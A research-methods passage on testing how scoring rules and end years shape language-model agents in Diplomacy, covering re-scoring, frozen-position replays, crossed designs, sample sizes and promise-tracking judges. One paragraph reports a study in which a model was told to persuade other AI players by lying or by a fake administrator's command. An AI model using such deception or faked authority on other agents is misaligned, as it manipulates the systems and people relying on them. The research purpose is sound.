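A finding about language models in Diplomacy may hold only for the scoring rule and end year of the original experiment. Re-scoring the finished games is the check that takes the least compute. Replaying single turns under a different rule takes more, and running new games takes the most, but only new games show how a rule changes play from start to finish.

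### Re-scoring finished games

To re-score a game, a researcher needs each power's centre count after every Fall turn. A short script can then apply all four main rules, with and without a solo clause. If the top two agents swap places, as the invented agents in the previous section did, the claim that one is better depends on the rule. Researchers can seldom run this check from published averages. The win rates that Xu and colleagues report are enough to calculate a solo-only score, but a draw-size score also requires the number of survivors in each drawn game.

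Re-scoring tests only the metric, because the agents have already made their moves. Suppose an agent playing for sum of squares leaves a one-centre power alone. This would lower its score under draw-size scoring, but the agent might have eliminated that power if it had known that draw size counted. Re-scoring also can't overturn a finding about how often agents betray each other, because the orders, and therefore the number of stabs, are the same whichever rule the researcher applies afterwards.

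*LocusRL* (2026), a study of language models in other competitive games, takes this limit into account. It recalculates the results of recorded games as if a player had taken an immediate win it missed, and labels the new totals as counterfactual rather than as actual tests of the player.

Re-scoring is easier to justify when the agents never knew the metric, as in the *Democratizing Diplomacy* benchmark. A score that counts only solo wins would match those agents' instructions more closely than the published Game Score does.

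Cutting a log at an earlier year has the same flaw as changing the metric. Suppose the players know that a game will end in 1912, and a researcher scores the board of Fall 1908. In the timing model, a stab with four years left only breaks even, so a sensible agent may leave its ally alone. In the shortened log, that choice looks like a missed gain on the last turn. The cut also turns every solo after 1908 into a draw. If the players had no information about the end year, they couldn't have planned for 1912, and the cut is fair.

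### Replaying a frozen position

A researcher can instead restore a saved position, change only the stated rule or end year, and let the agents play the turn again. Duffy and colleagues built a tool for this kind of experiment, Critical State Analysis. It replays one phase of a game 30 to 120 times under each condition, using about 1/80 of the tokens needed to play the same number of full games to 1930. An experiment with 120 replays costs less than $10.

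They used it to test prompts and persuasion, but not scoring rules. In the persuasion experiment, they restored a position from 1920 in which every other power rated Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by one of six methods, and ran 20 trials of each. They counted a success when another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy after one round of talks. Lying succeeded 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command 31%. The trials didn't show whether the powers that were won over then stopped attacking Turkey.

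A test of scoring rules should therefore count orders. The researcher could replay the last Fall turn on the board of 12, 10, 7 and 5 centres, with two of the leader's centres open to attack by its ally. The agents would be told that the game uses draw-size scoring in half the replays and sum of squares in the other half, and the researcher would count how often the ally attacks. To test the end year, the researcher could use the same position and tell the agents that the game ends in 1908 or 1912.

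In the benchmark's software, the end year is one line of the prompt, but the objective is harder to replace. Duffy and colleagues state the goal of 18 centres in both the general instructions and the prompt for orders. The saved position also contains goals and diary entries that the agent wrote while pursuing the old objective. Keeping them gives the agent conflicting instructions, but deleting them removes its memory of who kept their promises. One solution is to delete only the goals, in every condition, and have the agent write new ones before it negotiates.

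Replays also need a control that repeats the original prompt, because language models can give different answers to the same input. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which players vote to eliminate suspects. The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the days with one player's messages reworded. Even when they reworded nothing, 14.2% of the other players' votes differed from the original game. The largest effect of rewording was about 4 percentage points, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Without the unchanged replays, they could have mistaken ordinary variation for a large effect of rewording.

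A rule's wording, as well as its content, can affect how agents play. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that a new framing of a bluffing game raised GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate from 8% to at least 65%, but left Claude Haiku's near 59%. Their first release had reported a different result because of an error in the analysis code. Researchers testing scoring rules should word each rule in at least two ways. If rewording a rule changes agents' behavior as much as switching to another rule does, the apparent effect of the switch may come from the wording.

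### What a single turn leaves out

A frozen turn ends before anyone can retaliate, so it shows the temptation to stab but not the consequences. It also starts from a board that the players reached under the old rule. Under draw-size scoring, they might have eliminated the smallest power years earlier, and the position would never have arisen.

Replaying one position many times can also give a false sense of precision. With 120 replays, the standard error of a 50% stab rate is 4.6 percentage points, but the estimate applies only to that position. Replaying 40 positions a few times each is usually more informative.

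Chan (2026), in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared replays of this kind with full games. Seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China, and Chan changed only the instructions given to Han, the weakest state. Before giving orders, Han had to reflect on a tarot spread in some games and on a general strategic prompt in others. Han's units held their positions in 61.2% of orders with tarot and 44.3% with the general prompt.

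Chan then took 40 saved positions, removed Han's memories of earlier games, and tested three kinds of reflection eight times each at every position, for 960 replies. Tarot changed some of Han's moves, but the difference in how often Han held disappeared. Chan concludes that the effect in full games arose from accumulated memory and interaction between the players. That would seriously limit what frozen replays can show. However, each condition in the full games was a single series with continuous memory, so part of the difference may have come from how that series happened to develop.

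A researcher could also restore a position from two years before the end and play the game out from there. This takes more compute than replaying one turn but far less than a full game, and it gives an ally time to retaliate or strike first.

### A crossed experiment with full games

Full games can test the scoring rule, the end year and the announcement of the end together. In a crossed design, every rule appears with every end year, both announced and hidden. With two rules and two years, this gives eight combinations, but six sets of games are enough:

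| Set | Scoring rule | What the players know about the end | Play stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw-size | 1908 | 1908 |
| 2 | Draw-size | 1912 | 1912 |
| 3 | Draw-size | No year given | 1912 |
| 4 | Sum-of-squares | 1908 | 1908 |
| 5 | Sum-of-squares | 1912 | 1912 |
| 6 | Sum-of-squares | No year given | 1912 |

Sets 3 and 6 cover both hidden endings. Their players can't tell whether a game will end in 1908 or 1912, so the researcher can score each game at both dates. The two scores from a game aren't independent, so the researcher has to analyze them as a pair.

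The prompt for the hidden games should say that the end is unknown, or models may assume a length. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) has suitable wording, though for a different game. Its players read that relations continue for "an undetermined number of rounds" and that nobody will announce the conclusion in advance.

In each set, the tested model plays 112 games, 16 with each power, against six copies of one fixed model. Duffy and colleagues always used France to reduce the variation between games, and acknowledge that their results may not apply to other powers. Playing each power equally often avoids this problem, and the analysis can still allow for differences in strength between the powers. All seven players receive the same scoring rule and the same information about when the game ends. Giving this information only to the tested model would be a narrower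 test, because the other players would have no reason to expect a last-turn stab.

The incentives worked out earlier predict these signs:

| Change | Measure | Predicted sign |
|---|---|---|
| Draw-size to sum of squares | Stabs in an announced last Fall that leave the victim alive | + |
| Draw-size to sum of squares | Small powers eliminated | − |
| Draw-size to sum of squares | Leaders risking a draw to try for a solo | − |
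| Draw-size to sum of squares | Small powers letting a leader solo | + |
| Announced end moved from 1908 to 1912 | Stabs from 1905 to 1908 | − |
| Announced end moved from 1908 to 1912 | Solos | + |
| Hidden end to announced end | Stabs in the last Fall | + |

The design also tests whether the effect of announcing when the game ends depends on the scoring rule. The announcement should increase last-Fall stabs more under sum-of-squares scoring than under draw-size scoring.

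Changing the rule could raise or lower the total number of solos, because leaders may attempt fewer while small powers resist them less. These effects could cancel out, so reporting only the solo rate might hide both changes in behaviour.

A result of zero is also ambiguous, because the tested model may have misunderstood the rule, ignored it, or tried to respond and written poor orders. Asking the model to score a few sample boards beforehand can rule out a misunderstanding.

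### How many games it takes

If an agent solos in a proportion p of n independent games, the standard error of its solo rate is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A 25% rate over 20 games, the benchmark's sample size, has a standard error of 9.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

Comparing two conditions takes many more games. The usual formula for the number in each condition is:

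n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 25% solo rate from a 35% one takes about 325 games per condition, while distinguishing 25% from 50% takes about 55. A small experiment can therefore detect a large effect, but a null result from one should not be taken as evidence of no effect.

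The crossed design has 672 games, 336 for each scoring rule, which is just enough to detect a 10-point difference between rules. Comparing the two announced end years uses 224 games for each and could detect a difference of about 12 points. In a balanced design, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many games as detecting a main effect of the same size.

Duffy and colleagues spent between $15 and $250 to test a model over 20 games. At those prices, 672 games would cost about $500 to $8,400, and less in practice because their games could run to 1925. Paquette and colleagues have used samples of this size, playing about 1,000 games for several pairings of their no-press agents, although those agents didn't have to negotiate.

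### Why the game is the unit

A full-press game can contain hundreds of messages and orders, and it is tempting to treat each one as a separate observation. But one early betrayal can affect every later promise in the same game. If each game has m promises, and ρ is the correlation between promises within a game, the number of promises exaggerates the amount of evidence by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

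Suppose eight games contain 100 promises each. If the correlation between promises in the same game is 0.1, the variance of their average is 10.9 times what it would be if they were independent, so the 800 promises carry about as much information as 73 independent ones. The seven players' results aren't independent either, since under most of the main rules one player's gain lowers the others' scores.

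The simplest remedy is to calculate one figure per game and compare these figures. Another is to resample whole games when estimating the margin of error, as Li and colleagues did for Werewolf.

If agents carry memories from one game to the next, even whole games can't be treated as independent observations. Chan ran four separate series under the same conditions, and the rate at which one state broke into a rival's home territory ranged from 40% to 100%. The p-value for one of Chan's main results, the success of the state of Qin when Han used tarot, was 0.007 with six games, 0.091 with ten, and 0.006 after new games replaced those from interrupted series. In a test of scoring rules, agents should start every game without memories of earlier ones, unless the experiment has many separate series for each rule.

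Technical failures can also be more common in some conditions than in others. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) warns that running many games at once can cause more timeouts, and that the default actions that replace missing answers may hurt one side more than the other. It analyses any condition with an unusual failure rate separately. In Diplomacy, researchers should run all six sets at the same time and under the same load, so that the effects of a busy server aren't mistaken for effects of the scoring rule.

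### Measuring behaviour as well as score

Changing the scoring rule can change scores even when agents play the same way, so researchers need other measures to see whether behaviour changed. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) shows how to find betrayals in human games from the orders alone. It treats support for another player's unit as clear evidence of friendship, and the first hostile act after a series of friendly ones as the betrayal. The method needs no judge to interpret messages, so it also works in no-press games. It misses allies who keep the peace without supporting each other, and it can mistake a clash between orders written in good faith for a hostile act.

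The number of opportunities for last-year stabs also matters, because a power with no ally on its border can't stab one. Researchers could count the Fall turns in which a power could have taken an ally's centre, given everyone else's orders, and report in how many of them it tried.

A count of eliminations should separate out powers that held only one or two centres a year earlier, since draw-size scoring makes these worth eliminating. If the software has no vote to end the game, a message proposing a draw has no direct effect, and the number of such messages measures only what the agents talk about.

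A solo doesn't by itself show that anyone allowed it. Diplomacy resolves orders without chance, so a researcher can replay the winning turn with every legal alternative for the smallest power, keeping everyone else's orders the same. If any alternative would have kept the leader at 17 centres, that power could have stopped the solo. It chose without seeing the leader's orders, so one such case may be a wrong guess. A higher rate of such cases under sum of squares than under draw-size scoring would be better evidence that sum of squares weakened resistance.

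Other benchmarks offer measures of cooperation. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) counts how many support orders an agent gives to other players' units and how many of those succeed. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures the stability and duration of alliances. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), which studies a different conquest game, separately reports how often negotiations end in a deal and how often players follow through. Reporting the two separately would help here, because an agent that expects to betray its neighbours might make fewer promises.

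Some measures of betrayal already contain a scoring rule. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from Cicero to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive. Cicero learned to value positions by sum of squares, so the model may misestimate which proposals benefit a player in a game with draw-size scoring. A researcher who used it to compare the two rules would be applying sum-of-squares values to both.

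### Tracking promises

Promise tracking covers agreements that never lead to a support order. But the method Duffy and colleagues used to count broken promises, described in the previous section, has several weaknesses for testing scoring rules or end years. One is that if a message seems to contain several promises, the method keeps only the one the judge is most confident about.

The method also checks only the orders that immediately follow the messages, so it can miss broken long-term promises. These promises matter most for a test of end years. If France promises in Spring 1907 to leave a neighbour alone until the end of the game, the method counts the promise as kept if France doesn't attack that Spring, even if it attacks in the last Fall.

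The judge's instructions also define promises broadly, including suggestions that begin with "Let's" or "We should". If France proposes a joint attack and drops the plan after Italy declines, the judge may record a broken promise. This may help explain why all four models appeared to break most of their promises to attack.

The judge agreed with itself 84% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. Comparing a judge with itself also can't detect mistakes it makes every time.

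Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a stronger check for a related task in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. Three experts labelled the negotiation tactics in 128 messages, and the researchers measured how closely several language models agreed with those labels. They used Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is more reliable than kappa when one label is much more common than the others. The models agreed with the experts more closely when given written instructions and examples, and on average the models did better than crowd workers had.

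In a test of scoring rules, experts should label a sample of promises from every condition without knowing which condition each promise came from. If the judge's error rate were the same under every rule, its errors would mostly obscure a difference between rules. But the judge could make more mistakes under one rule than another, because agents playing for draw size may write about draws and alliances in ways that agents playing for centres don't.

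### What researchers have tested so far

No published experiment appears to vary only the scoring rule while language models play full-press Diplomacy. In the closest experiments, Mukobi and colleagues changed the scoring in Welfare Diplomacy together with the build rules and the prompts. Duffy and colleagues varied how aggressive the instructions were, and Chan varied one player's reflections, instead of the scoring rule.

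Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a large Qwen model on full-press games with only one reward formula. The model earned a point for each centre it gained and lost one for each centre it lost, with a bonus for holding more centres than it started with and a small reward for sending messages. Training cost about $30,000. Repeating the work with a second reward formula would directly test how a scoring rule shapes a trained agent, but it would need longer games. Theirs lasted ten phases, or about three game years. By then few powers have been eliminated, so a draw-size reward would be nearly the same for everyone.

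The signs predicted for the crossed design therefore remain unconfirmed for language models. The webDiplomacy records described earlier allow a comparison of rules among human players, but those players chose which games to join.

### A reporting checklist

A paper on language models in Diplomacy should report:

- the scoring formula, including what a solo gives the winner and the losers
- the end year, and exactly what the agents knew about it
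- the full prompts, including a late-game example with the agent's own stored goals
- the model version in each of the seven seats, and the number of games with each power
- every power's centre count after each Fall turn
- rates of solos, draws and eliminations, with margins of error based on whole games
- invalid orders, timeouts and default moves in each condition
- the definition of a stab or broken promise, and how well the judge agreed with people
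- the results under all four main scoring rules, with the main measure chosen in advance
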